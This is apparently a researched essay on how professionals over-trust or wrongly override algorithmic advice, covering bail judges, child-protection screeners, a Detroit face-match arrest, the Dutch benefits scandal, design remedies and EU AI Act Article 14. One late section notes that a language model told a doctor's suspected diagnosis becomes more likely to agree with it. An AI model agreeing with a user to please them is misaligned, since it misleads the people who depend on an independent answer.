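Bail judges have a narrower task than sentencing judges, which makes their mistakes easier to identify. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States where the law required judges to consider only whether a defendant would miss court or be arrested again before trial. An algorithm scored both risks and recommended release or detention. The data cover 37,855 cases and 62 judges from 2016 to 2020.

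Judges overrode 54% of the recommendations to detain and 12% of the recommendations to release. Much of this gap could arise without any reaction to the tool, because judges released 83% of defendants overall. If their decisions had been unrelated to the recommendations, they would have overridden 83% of the recommendations to detain and 17% of the recommendations to release. Angelova and colleagues also counted defendants as detained if they could not pay the bail that the judge had set, so some apparent overrides of release recommendations may reflect a lack of money. A better measure of the tool's influence is the change in decisions at the point where the recommendation switched from release to detain. The release rate fell by nearly 14 percentage points there.

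To assess the overrides, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate, so that leniency didn't count against the judge. If a judge released 83 of 100 defendants, for example, they compared that group with the 83 defendants who had the lowest risk scores. If fewer of the algorithm's 83 would have missed court or been rearrested, the judge's departures from its ranking made her decisions less accurate.

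A detained defendant cannot miss court, so nobody knows what would have happened to the people the algorithm would have released but the judge did not. The researchers could estimate this because cases reached judges more or less at random, and lenient judges released many of the same kinds of people that strict judges detained. The researchers plotted misconduct against release rates for defendants below a given risk score, then extended the line to the point where every such defendant would go free.

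By this measure, overrides increased misconduct by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or 15% of the usual rate. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of the judges did no better than if they had chosen their overrides at random.

Confirmation bias is one possible cause of bad overrides, which resemble missed corrections, but the evidence on the weaker judges points at least partly to overreaction to a vivid event rather than loyalty to an earlier opinion about the defendant. These judges detained more low-risk defendants after hearing an unrelated case in which someone on pretrial release had been arrested for a serious violent crime. A graph in the National Bureau of Economic Research summary *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024) shows their release rate falling by about 12 percentage points at its lowest.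 The weaker judges also said in a survey that they gave more weight to demographic factors such as race, which would fit selective adherence better. The stronger judges emphasised mental health, drug use and whether the defendant could afford bail.

The method cannot detect automation bias. A judge who followed every ranking would match the algorithm's performance, errors included, so the study would record no loss from her behaviour. The method measures the harm from mistaken overrides but not from mistaken acceptances, so its results are not evidence that confirmation bias is the bigger problem in court.

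### Following the tool to avoid blame

Judges may also follow a tool because it protects them. Virginia had a separate risk score for sex offenders, which could lengthen the recommended sentence but not shorten it. Yet sentences for sex offenders fell overall after courts adopted it. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that a low score gave judges political cover, since they could point to it if someone they released reoffended. A judge faces a public outcry when someone she releases commits a crime, but hardly anyone notices when she imprisons someone who would not have reoffended.

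Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, studied a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not others. Lenient recommendations made lenient decisions 30% to 40% more common in marginal cases. McKay (2025) reports in *Who decides?* that adding recommendations changed judges' decisions even when the algorithm's predictions stayed the same, so better information about risk may not explain the effect.

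Political pressure can also push judges to follow harsher recommendations. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that judges up for re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain just before the vote. Their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct barely changed. These judges are unlikely to have become worse at checking the tool for only a few weeks. They probably knew what they thought of each defendant but decided that disagreeing with the tool was too risky, which would look the same as automation bias in a court file.

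### When call screeners saw the wrong score

A software fault in Pennsylvania came closer to a test of automation bias. In August 2016, Allegheny County began giving child-protection call screeners a risk score from 1 to 20 to help them decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. When the predicted risk of a child's removal from home was 18 or higher, the tool labelled the report a "mandatory screen-in", and a screener needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate. The county later discovered that the system had miscalculated some of its inputs, often by recording a zero where a family had a history with public services. As a result, some of the scores screeners saw were too low and others were too high.

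In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with those the screeners had seen. Their data covered 11,802 reports from before and after the tool's introduction, excluding reports the county had to investigate by law.

| Type of report | Share investigated |
|---|---|
| Correct score in the mandatory range, before the tool | 58% |
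| Correct score in the mandatory range, after the tool | 71% |
| Shown to screeners as mandatory | 66% |
| Shown as mandatory by mistake | 57% |

The overall rate of investigation stayed at about 45%, but the tool changed which families the county investigated. Screeners were less likely to follow a mandatory label when it was wrong. They also seemed to spot scores that were too low. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have had a higher score, compared with about 30% of the rest. When investigators visited these families, they opened a case for more than half of those whose score should have been higher, but only 15% of the others.

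This is good evidence against the strongest form of automation bias, in which people rely on the score alone. Screeners who did that would have treated all reports with the same displayed score alike. The screeners could still see the original records, and they had learned the job before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues wonder whether screeners who started after 2016 would do as well.

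The evidence on commission errors is less reassuring. Screeners investigated 57% of the reports that the tool had wrongly labelled mandatory, almost the same rate as for genuinely high-risk reports before the tool was introduced. They would have investigated some of these reports anyway, since a report just below the cutoff is still serious. But if the usual rate for such reports was 50%, the false label would have caused about 7 unnecessary investigations per 100 reports. Screeners could have been good at noticing the tool's errors and still been swayed by some of them.

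Screeners may not have noticed errors in the score. The errors were not random, and families whose correct score was 19 probably prompted more alarming phone calls than families whose correct score was 12. A screener who listened carefully to the caller and never opened the family's records would have investigated the first group more often, even if both groups had a displayed score of 12. She would then have corrected the tool without knowing that it was wrong. The data also cannot reveal confirmation bias, because nobody recorded what screeners thought after the call and before they saw the score.

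Later versions of the tool have made it easier to follow its recommendations. According to *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (2024), a paper from the county's human services department, the software now selects "screen in" by default for high-risk reports and "screen out" for some low-risk ones. Supervisors regularly override both defaults.

### Experiments with real families

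*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) describes a randomised experiment involving 4,681 children in a large Colorado county between November 2020 and March 2022. Teams of about six social workers met each weekday morning to decide which reports to investigate. For randomly chosen families, the teams could look up a score from 1 to 20 that predicted whether each child would be placed in foster care within two years. For the others, the screen showed no score.

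Children whose families had a score available later had 29% fewer hospital visits for injuries. The published standard error implies a range of roughly 6% to 51%, so the true effect could be much smaller or larger. The hospital analysis also used only children reported in the first year. This restriction was not in the original plan, but the results were similar for the full sample.

The teams seem to have achieved this by choosing better among children with similar scores. Investigators found injuries on about 11% of the children they visited when the team had the score, compared with 6% when it didn't. Children whom the teams decided not to investigate also came to less harm afterwards when the team had the score, although that difference just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The teams were not simply doing what the score suggested. They investigated about 30% of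 reports with or without it, and they investigated high-scoring children no more often when they could see it. An earlier draft reported that teams became slightly less responsive to risk when they had the tool, but Grimon and Mills traced that result to 544 children whose cases had gone to overflow groups that never used it.

Meeting notes suggest this was because the score summarised a family's history but left out the current allegation. With the history already summarised, teams paid more attention to what the caller had just reported, which adult had custody and every child in the home, whereas automation bias would have led them to consider less information.

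One possible reason the social workers did better than the bail judges is that they knew the allegation, which their tool did not have. The allegation is often the most important fact about a child protection report. The bail judges got most of their information from a written report that contained everything the algorithm had used, plus extra details, such as an out-of-state address, that misled many of them.

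The Colorado trial also provides a test of selective adherence, in which people accept only the advice that fits a stereotype. Without the tool, teams investigated Black children with low risk scores about 60 percentage points more often than other children with low scores. This gap largely disappeared when teams could see the scores, whereas selective adherence would have led them to ignore a low score for a Black child. But the trial included only 170 Black children, and the smallest group in this comparison had 23, so the size of the change is very uncertain.

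About 170 social workers took part over the 17 months. Grimon and Mills point out that the randomised pretrial study by Imai and colleagues, by contrast, evaluated how a single judge used an algorithm. Random assignment can show whether the tool changed that judge's decisions, but not what a typical judge would do, a serious limitation given how much the bail judges differed from one another.

Two other studies of child protection found different patterns. *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State* (Haim and Vaithianathan, 2026) examined a county in the western United States where, because of a software quirk, a risk score could be displayed in morning meetings but not in afternoon ones. In about 130,000 observations from 2020 to 2023, having the score slightly reduced investigations of low-risk reports. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh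 and Lombardo, 2026) reported a randomised evaluation of 4,752 child referrals in Northampton County, where supervisors used a score to decide which cases needed closer scrutiny.

| Study | Children with low scores | Children with high scores |
|---|---|---|
| Grimon and Mills | Fewer investigations of Black children | No increase in investigations |
| Haim and Vaithianathan | Slightly fewer investigations | No clear change |
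| Baron and colleagues | Little change | More foster placements and services |

The supervisors in Northampton County came closest to following the score. This is not evidence of automation bias, because the county wanted supervisors to follow good advice, and the advice seems to have been good. The county received fewer new reports of maltreatment about children whose supervisors had the score, although part of that drop could come from the foster placements themselves, if people are less likely to report a child who no longer lives at home.

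None of these studies showed professionals deferring more to the tool as they got used to it. In the county Haim and Vaithianathan studied, the effects were concentrated in the early months and then faded. Virginia's judges also appeared to use their scores less over time, and Grimon and Mills found no sign that the tool's effect changed during the trial. Complacency should increase reliance over time. It may develop only when users can see that a tool is nearly always right, and judges and social workers seldom get such clear feedback, since a judge, for example, never learns whether someone she jailed would have reoffended.

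### Police officers and a face match

Police officers sometimes resist decision-support tools and sometimes defer to them. Some ignore the "hot spots" that predictive policing software identifies for patrol, perhaps because they trust their own knowledge of the area. But some officers have also interfered with the antennae on their patrol cars so that managers couldn't listen to them. Officers who do both may object more to supervision than to the forecast.

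In a well-known case, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in January 2020 for stealing watches from a shop, which he had not done. Facial recognition software had matched a still from the shop's security video to his driving licence photo, and the report of the match warned that it was not grounds for an arrest. Police then showed a line-up that included his photo to a security contractor who had watched the video but had not witnessed the theft, and she picked Williams.

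The case began with something close to automation bias, because police did not suspect Williams before the match and had no prior judgement for it to confirm. Once they had a suspect, the line-up supported the match without really testing it. Facial recognition software picks out people who resemble the person in the picture, so a witness who compares the photos with the same video is likely to choose the person the software matched. Her choice mostly repeated the match, although it looked like separate evidence. The radiologists who treated an AI's reading of an X-ray as independent of their own made a similar mistake. An alibi or a phone record would have been a better test, because neither depends on what Williams looks like.

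Wrongful arrests that make the news don't show how officers usually treat a match, because a match that a detective checks and discards leaves little public trace. Without knowing how many matches officers reject, nobody can calculate how often they defer to a wrong one. It would also help to separate cases in which the software supplied the suspect from cases in which officers already had someone in mind, since only in the latter could the match have confirmed an existing suspicion.

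### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authorities used an algorithm to help make decisions about childcare benefits, and nationality was one of the features it used to make predictions. The resulting decisions discriminated against minority groups. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc see the scandal as an example of selective adherence. Automation bias could also explain it, if officials treated a flag as proof and didn't check the family's file.

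A model that uses nationality can produce discrimination even if officials show neither confirmation bias nor automation bias, so the outcome alone cannot establish whether they did. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 claims from Dutch citizens and 1,000 from foreign nationals, 10% of the claims in each group contain errors. The model flags 50 of the Dutch claims and 200 of the foreign ones, and is no better than chance at finding the errors.

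| How officials treat the flags | Dutch claimants penalised | Foreign claimants penalised |
|---|---|---|
| They check every flagged claim fairly | 5 | 20 |
| They accept every flag (automation bias) | 50 | 200 |
| They check flagged Dutch claims but accept flags on foreign ones (selective adherence) | 5 | 200 |

Foreign claimants do worse in all three rows. In the first row, officials penalise only people whose claims contain errors, but they penalise four times as many foreign claimants as others because the model checked very few of the others. In the second and third rows, they penalise 180 foreign claimants who did nothing wrong.

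Automation bias and selective adherence would have led officials to treat Dutch claimants differently. Officials who deferred to the model in general would have penalised many blameless Dutch families whose claims it flagged, while officials who deferred only when a flag matched their suspicions would have cleared most of them. Investigators could test this by re-examining a random sample of flagged claims from Dutch and other claimants. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc's experiment with civil servants cannot answer the question, because it took place after the scandal. Even re-examining the files could not rule out that managers told officials to treat flagged families harshly, whatever the officials believed.

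## Designing the tool and the procedure around it

Most remedies for automation bias encourage professionals to rely on their own judgement, while remedies for confirmation bias encourage them to doubt it. A remedy for one bias can therefore make the other worse, so an organisation should work out which errors do it more harm before choosing a remedy.

### Which errors cost more

Suppose an expert answers 1,000 questions, each with two possible answers, and gets 80% of them right. The table compares four tools she might use. Two make mistakes unrelated to hers, and two tend to go wrong on the same questions as she does.

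| | Both right | Only the expert right | Only the tool right | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool right in 90%, unrelated mistakes | 720 | 80 | 180 | 20 |
| Tool right in 90%, 80 of its 100 mistakes shared | 780 | 20 | 120 | 80 |
| Tool right in 70%, unrelated mistakes | 560 | 240 | 140 | 60 |
| Tool right in 70%, 150 of its 300 mistakes shared | 650 | 150 | 50 | 150 |

If their mistakes are unrelated, the expert and the 90% tool disagree in 260 cases, and the tool is right in 180 of them. A rule that made her keep her own answer more often, without helping her see when the tool was wrong, would cause 18 missed corrections for every 8 reversal errors it prevented. She disagrees with the 70% tool in 380 cases and is right in 240 of them, so the same rule would cause 14 missed corrections for every 24 reversal errors it prevented.

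These counts weight all errors equally. In breast screening, missing a cancer is usually worse than sending a healthy woman for another test. A hospital might therefore want its radiologists to defer to the tool readily when it finds something suspicious, but reluctantly when it finds nothing.

Shared mistakes are harder to deal with. If the expert also makes 80 of the 90%-accurate tool's mistakes, both are wrong in 80 cases instead of 20. They also disagree less often, in 140 cases instead of 260, which may look reassuring. Even an expert who settled every disagreement correctly would get 80 answers wrong.

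The ideal remedy would help experts tell good advice from bad, and so reduce both reversal errors and missed corrections. But many remedies seem mainly to change how much people rely on the tool.

### Judgement before advice, or after it

An organisation can require professionals to record their own answer before they see the tool's. This should reduce reversal errors, including omission errors, because a radiologist, for example, has to search the whole image before she learns what the software marked. The requirement may also increase missed corrections, because she has already committed to an answer.

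*Who Goes First?* (2022) reports an experiment in which 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with an AI tool. Those who gave a provisional answer before seeing the AI's findings agreed with those findings less, whether or not they were right. When they disagreed with the AI, they were also less likely to ask a colleague for a second opinion.

If experts become less willing to follow both good and bad advice, the effect on accuracy depends on the tool. Suppose the expert in the example follows the tool in 70% of their disagreements when she sees its advice first, and in 50% when she answers first. These percentages are invented. Suppose also that the tool's mistakes are unrelated to hers.

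| In 1,000 cases | Advice first | Own answer first |
|---|---|---|
| 90% tool: reversal errors | 56 | 40 |
| 90% tool: missed corrections | 54 | 90 |
| 90% tool: all wrong answers | 130 | 150 |
| 70% tool: reversal errors | 168 | 120 |
| 70% tool: missed corrections | 42 | 70 |
| 70% tool: all wrong answers | 270 | 250 |

If she answers first, she makes slightly more mistakes with the good tool and slightly fewer with the poor one. But with the poor tool she makes more mistakes than the 200 she would make alone, whether or not she answers first, so the better remedy is to stop using it.

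*The Devil's Advocate*, which describes an experiment with 30 experienced physiatrists (doctors who specialise in rehabilitation), argues that experts resist late advice because it invites a direct comparison with their own judgement. A contradiction then stands out, and it may threaten senior doctors whose standing depends on deciding for themselves. That would be a motivated form of confirmation bias. But the resistance may also be reasonable, because a doctor who has already studied the case knows more about it than one who has just opened the file, and so has better grounds for disagreeing.

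The reluctance to consult a colleague is easier to fix, because a hospital can make a second opinion automatic whenever the recorded answer differs from the tool's advice.

When experts record their answer before seeing the tool's, they cannot have copied the tool, so agreement between the two is stronger evidence that the answer is correct. The record also lets the organisation count all three kinds of error.

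There is not yet enough evidence to recommend, for every profession, whether to show an AI's advice after an initial judgment or alongside the case information. *Designing AI-Based Work Processes* describes the question of when to show physicians the advice as largely unexplored. Its experiment compares advice given after an initial diagnosis with advice given alongside the clinical information, and includes a control condition. Without a control, one order could look better even if both left physicians worse off than before.

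### Making people stop and think

Recording an answer first is a cognitive forcing function, a feature that interrupts quick acceptance of the AI's advice and makes the user think. Others make the user wait before the advice appears or show it only on request. These features should reduce reversal errors, but they could increase missed corrections if people use the extra time to defend their first idea.

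*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) compared three cognitive forcing designs with ordinary explanations in an experiment with 199 people. The forcing designs reduced overreliance on the AI, but participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced it most. The designs also helped people who enjoy effortful thinking more than people who don't. The participants were not professionals using a tool at work, where an unpopular feature may not last long.

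Interruptions also take time. A thirty-second wait in each of 1,000 cases adds more than eight hours of work, and a police officer chasing a car cannot wait at all. An organisation could save time by interrupting only some decisions. Interrupting people only when the tool contradicts them may be the wrong choice, because they already slow down then, as they did in the self-diagnosis experiment. A pause when the tool agrees would do more to prevent false confirmation, but most of those pauses would interrupt correct decisions.

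### Explanations

In principle, an explanation could reduce all three errors. An expert might recognize bad advice, even when it is welcome, by seeing that the reason for it is bad, and she might correct her own mistake if the tool gives a good reason. But a plausible reason for a wrong answer could cause a reversal error or strengthen a false confirmation. In the experiment with the escape-route tool, explanations had no clear effect on trust or choices.

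Mehrotra and colleagues tested explanations on retired police officers and online workers. In each of eight rounds, participants read fictional police notes, chose an area to patrol, saw the AI's choice and then made a final choice. They received an explanation in text, graphics or both, or no explanation. Among the 180 online workers, no format significantly affected any measure of whether they trusted the AI when they should. There were too few officers to test this effect.

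On average, the officers chose correctly in about four of the eight rounds and the online workers in about three. The researchers had decided in advance which choices were correct, since nobody can know where a patrol would do most good. According to their list of rounds, the AI was right in four and the police notes in five, so an officer who always followed the notes would have scored higher than the average officer.

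The participants' comments suggest why explanations helped so little. Half of the officers wrote that they reasoned for themselves before looking at the AI's recommendation. Twelve online workers said that when an explanation was hard to follow, they accepted the AI's choice because checking it was too much work. A long explanation may therefore encourage people to accept the AI's choice without checking it, which the explanation should prevent.

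Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the hidden layer*, counted reversal errors directly. They gave 200 online participants advice from an AI and asked them whether each of twelve cars was worth more or less than $15,000. The AI was 98% accurate as built, but the researchers altered some of its input so that it would be right only half the time in the experiment. About half of the participants also saw how much each feature of the car had influenced the AI's answer.

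The average participant made about one reversal error and corrected 0.6 errors, so the AI did slightly more harm than good. Participants who found its reasoning clearer made more reversal errors but also corrected more mistakes. Matschak and colleagues argue that clear reasoning helps people notice bad advice, but also makes them more likely to follow it because it leads them to see the AI as competent and hold it responsible for the result.

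The experiment provides weaker evidence for this than it seems to. The researchers randomised only whether participants saw explanations. Based on the published correlations, participants with explanations made about 0.3 more reversal errors over the twelve cars and corrected about 0.1 more mistakes, and neither difference was statistically significant. The rest of the argument depends on correlations among participants' ratings and choices. Someone who already trusts an AI may describe its reasoning as clear for that reason.

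The paper also concludes that explanations increase reliance on wrong advice without a matching gain from right advice. Yet perceived clarity had almost the same overall association with reversal errors (0.173) as with corrected mistakes (0.174). This looks more like a general rise in reliance than a particular tendency to follow bad advice. Such a rise would do harm with this AI, which was wrong half the time, but might help with a much more accurate one.

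### Warnings about the tool's errors

A warning takes almost no effort to add. By making people trust the tool less, it should reduce reversal errors but could cause missed corrections. It could also reduce false confirmation if people remember it when the tool agrees with them.

In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) tested warnings in three experiments with students and online participants. Participants imagined they were clinicians and decided whether tissue samples showed an invented disease. In one version, a sample was positive if dark cells outnumbered light ones. An AI recommended an answer for 60 samples and was wrong about ten, all with the same 40-to-60 mix of colours. People could easily have judged nearly all of those ten correctly without the AI.

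| Share of errors on samples the AI got wrong | Warned | Not warned | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: "20% of the recommendations" are wrong | 13% | 29% | Not tested |
| Experiment 2: AI can be biased and make errors | 17% | 30% | Not tested |
| Experiment 3: same warning as in experiment 2 | 32% | 35% | 4% |

The warnings seemed to work well in the first two experiments but made little difference in the third, even though it used the same warning as the second. Participants without an AI almost never made these errors, so most of the errors in the third experiment came from participants who would have judged correctly without the tool's advice.

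In the first experiment, another group read that 80% of the recommendations were correct, which is equivalent to 20% being wrong. This group made errors on 20% of the samples the AI got wrong. Vicente and Matute conclude that emphasising the risk of error is better than emphasising accuracy. But the groups given the two descriptions did not differ significantly, so the wording may not matter.

Participants later classified samples without the AI. In the third experiment, those who had used it without a warning still misclassified 24% of the samples of the kind it had got wrong, compared with 15% for those who had received a warning and 6% for those who had never used it. This suggests that people can learn a tool's mistakes and repeat them when working without it. The difference between people with and without a warning was again not significant.

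In the first experiment, participants who had no information about the AI's accuracy followed many of its wrong recommendations. Yet they estimated afterwards that 22% of its recommendations were wrong, close to the true figure of 17%, which suggests they weren't simply unaware that it made mistakes. An average error rate also doesn't show users which recommendations to doubt. This AI was always wrong about one kind of sample and always right about the others, so a warning about that kind would have been far more useful. Matschak and colleagues recommend telling users about the known limits of a tool's explanations, though they did not test this.

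The experiments cannot show much about missed corrections, because the task was so easy that people made few mistakes for the AI to correct. For one kind of sample in the third experiment, the error rate was 13% without the AI, 5% with the AI and a warning, and 3% with the AI and no warning. The warning may have led people to reject a little good advice, but the difference is tiny. Professionals doing a harder task could lose more by rejecting good advice.

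### Evidence for and against each option

A tool could help the professional examine the possible answers instead of recommending one. In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, Miller (2023) proposed a design called evaluative AI, in which the tool supplies evidence for and against the options a person is considering. A police officer who thinks of the highway would see the evidence for and against it, and could then examine the town road in the same way.

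This design should reduce reversal errors because it gives officers no recommendation to copy. The main risk is confirmation bias. An officer might look up only the highway, read the supporting evidence closely, skim the rest, and become more confident in a wrong answer. A tool that always displays every serious option, with the evidence for and against it equally visible, would reduce this risk, but officers would need longer to read it.

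Hiding the tool's conclusion may also increase missed corrections. A good tool may combine hundreds of weak clues into an accurate prediction, and a person weighing those clues herself will probably do it less well. If the tool is right 90% of the time and the expert 80%, hiding its conclusion discards useful information. The design therefore seems best suited to decisions in which the expert knows important facts that the tool lacks.

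Miller's paper proposes such a tool but does not show how professionals would use it. Mehrotra and colleagues, who suggest it as an alternative to ordinary explanations, did not test it either. A fair test would use cases with known answers and compare officers who receive only the evidence with officers who also receive a recommendation.

### Questions and objections from the system

Jovchevski and colleagues discuss two ways to make a professional think harder about a recommendation. A reflection machine asks the professional questions, such as why the tool gave its advice, what else could explain the symptoms and which circumstances the tool might have overlooked. A defeater is a signal that something may be wrong with the advice. It can cast doubt on the data behind the advice, for example because a scan is blurred, or present evidence for a different conclusion.

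In one example, a medical tool recommends diagnosis A from a scan, then displays laboratory results that fit diagnosis B better. A doctor who would have accepted A now has to consider the conflict, which could prevent a reversal error. If she had already thought of A herself, seeing the conflict could prevent a false confirmation, which few other remedies would do.

The objection could also backfire. Suppose the doctor wrongly favours B and the tool rightly recommends A. The laboratory results then give her a reason to dismiss the correction. To avoid this, the system should also question the doctor's diagnosis. But the objections may come from the same records and methods as the recommendation. If a tool has overlooked a disease because its training data rarely included it, its objections are unlikely to mention that disease either.

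Doctors might defer to a reflection machine's questions, which would be a new form of automation bias. Jovchevski and colleagues think this risk is smaller, because a question does not offer an answer to copy. That is reasonable, but a question can still steer a doctor's thinking. If the system asks whether she has considered pneumonia, she will probably think of pneumonia more than of the diseases it didn't mention.

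They acknowledge other limits. Questions are impractical when people must decide in seconds, too many objections can overwhelm users, and people can start completing any compulsory step without thinking. They suggest varying the questions and responding to what the user writes. Their article argues for these tools on philosophical grounds and reports no new experiment, so it doesn't show how many errors the tools would prevent.

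### Second readers and reviews of agreement

Neither the professional nor the tool can detect some errors, so an organisation needs other ways to find them. One is to have a second professional judge the case without seeing the first opinion or the tool's advice. This could reveal any of the three errors, including false confirmation. If she sees either beforehand, her agreement is weaker evidence that the judgement is correct, as in the Detroit case, where a contractor picked the man the software had matched.

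Independent readers add a lot of work. Suppose a second expert, also right 80% of the time and with unrelated mistakes, re-examines the 740 cases in which the first expert independently agreed with the tool, which is right 90% of the time. She would dispute 16 of the 20 wrong answers, but also 144 of the 720 right ones. Somebody would have to settle 160 disputes to find 16 errors, and might introduce new ones.

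The second expert would do much better with the tool that shares the first expert's mistakes, disputing 64 of the 80 wrong answers, if she didn't share those mistakes herself. But she probably does if the tool and the first expert both learned them from the same profession. Someone from another specialty, or a later test result, might catch more.

A cheaper method is to review a sample of finished cases. Many organisations would start with overrides, where the professional rejected the tool's advice, because those stand out in the records. Suppose the expert follows the 90%-accurate tool in half of their disagreements, whether or not it is right.

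| | Errors among overrides | Errors among accepted recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated mistakes | 90 of 130 | 60 of 870 |
| 80 mistakes shared | 60 of 70 | 90 of 930 |

Overrides are worth reviewing because they contain more errors per file than accepted recommendations do, but all of those errors are missed corrections. Reversal errors and false confirmations both end with the professional giving the tool's answer, so they are recorded as accepted recommendations. When the tool shares the expert's mistakes, accepted recommendations contain more than half of all errors. A review that covers only overrides would miss every case where professionals trusted the tool too much. It would make them look only too stubborn, and it might teach them to stop disagreeing with the tool.

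Reviewers should therefore also take a random sample of accepted recommendations and judge each case before they see what the professional and the tool decided. If the professional and the tool make the same mistakes, 100 of these cases would contain about ten errors. The sample would show the error rate but would not catch most individual mistakes in time to help anyone.

### Test cases with known answers

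An organisation can also mix test cases into the normal workload, some of them with deliberately wrong advice. It knows the right answers, so it can see immediately whether people catch the errors. Cases with correct advice are just as necessary, because otherwise people who reject all advice would score best.

Test cases can reveal all three errors if professionals record their own answer before they see the tool's advice. False confirmation is the hardest to test for, because the organisation must find cases that its staff tend to get wrong and then supply advice containing the same mistake. Old cases that several colleagues misjudged would be a good source.

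Test results are more useful for assessing a department than one person. If someone accepts wrong advice in 6 of 20 test cases, the margin of error is about 20 percentage points either way, so a manager could easily penalize someone for a chance result. Test cases also make the tool look less reliable than it is. If a tool is right 90% of the time, adding 20 wrong recommendations to 1,000 genuine ones raises the error rate that staff see from 10% to nearly 12%. The system must also disclose that a test recommendation is false before anyone acts on it, or the test itself could harm a patient.

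All of these methods lack direct evidence. None of the experiments described so far tested whether reviews of accepted recommendations or occasional test cases reduce either bias over months of ordinary work. Hospitals and police forces could introduce the methods in some departments before others, choosing the order at random, and compare the results.

### Accountability for reasons

People may think more carefully if they know they will have to explain their decisions. In theory this could reduce all three errors, but the effect depends largely on what they have to explain. Jovchevski and colleagues report that in an experiment by Skitka and her colleagues, accountability reduced commission and omission errors only when participants had to answer for their overall performance or accuracy, not for another part of the task. The earlier study of professional pilots found no significant effect,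 so accountability may not work for everyone.

Many organisations ask for reasons only when someone overrides the tool. Jovchevski and colleagues point out that this makes disagreement harder and turns the tool's answer into the default. The practice should reduce missed corrections but increase reversal errors. That trade might be worthwhile if the tool is much better than its users, but it is a bad one if the organisation keeps a person in charge to catch the tool's errors.

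Asking professionals for reasons whichever way they decide would remove this imbalance. Matschak and colleagues propose that people who change their judgement after an explanation should have to say why, but they didn't test the idea. Their rule would also miss false confirmations, because the professional's judgement doesn't change. An organisation could instead ask for reasons in a random share of all cases and refuse "the tool agreed" as an answer.

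Accountability might have the opposite effect on people who want a particular conclusion. Kunda argued that such people already look for reasons that would satisfy a neutral observer, so a demand for reasons may just make them better at finding some. In *Can accountability moderate decision-makers’ biased processing of AI algorithmic advice?*, Busuioc and Alon-Barkat describe an experiment that repeats their earlier study of selective adherence but makes a random share of participants accountable before they decide. The experiment can show whether accountability reduces discrimination or only leads people to justify it more carefully.

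### Keeping the user's opinion from a language model

A doctor who writes "I think this is pneumonia, do you agree?" to a language model makes the model more likely to agree with her. She could instead describe the symptoms and ask for the most likely diagnoses. A hospital could build this into its software by recording the doctor's own diagnosis in a field that the model cannot read.

Withholding the clinician's diagnosis from the model should reduce false confirmations and missed corrections, because the model can't copy her diagnosis and is more likely to contradict it when it is wrong. It could also increase reversal errors, because the model will sometimes contradict a correct diagnosis that it would otherwise have repeated, and she may then change her mind.

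It is difficult to hide an opinion from the model completely. A doctor who suspects pneumonia will probably write more about the cough than about the sore leg, and a referral letter may name the suspected disease. Her opinion can also reflect information that she has not put into words, such as how ill the patient looked. She could ask for an independent answer first, then reveal her diagnosis and ask for the best arguments against it. If the model's answer shifts towards her diagnosis after that, the shift should count as only weak evidence that she is right.

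None of the experiments described so far compared professionals who told a model their opinion with professionals who withheld it. Researchers could test this by giving doctors the same cases and model, randomly deciding whether the software passes their first diagnosis to the model, and counting all three errors.

### What European law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires providers of "high-risk" AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. These include many systems used in hiring, public benefits, policing, courts and medical devices. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its abilities and limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system.

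The article names automation bias and requires that overseers be able to remain aware of "the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on a system's output, especially when the system gives recommendations for human decisions. It does not mention confirmation bias or require any measure against the rejection of correct advice. Clearer information about a tool's abilities might reduce such rejections, but officials can use the power to override to defend a prejudice as easily as to correct an error.

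Awareness is also a modest goal. Vicente and Matute tested warnings that made people aware that AI can be wrong, with mixed results. They note that current legislation does not define adequate human supervision or specify how to ensure it. A provider could probably cite a warning and a training course as steps towards awareness, although neither would prove that overseers catch errors.

These duties do not apply yet. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists, such as hiring and policing, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

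Article 14 is stricter about systems that identify people from a distance, for example by matching a face from a security video. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. EU or national lawmakers can exempt police and border authorities from this check if they consider it disproportionate. The check's value depends on what the two people look at. If both only compare the same blurred image with the face the software picked, they may well make the same mistake. Someone who checked where the suspect was that day could prove the match wrong.
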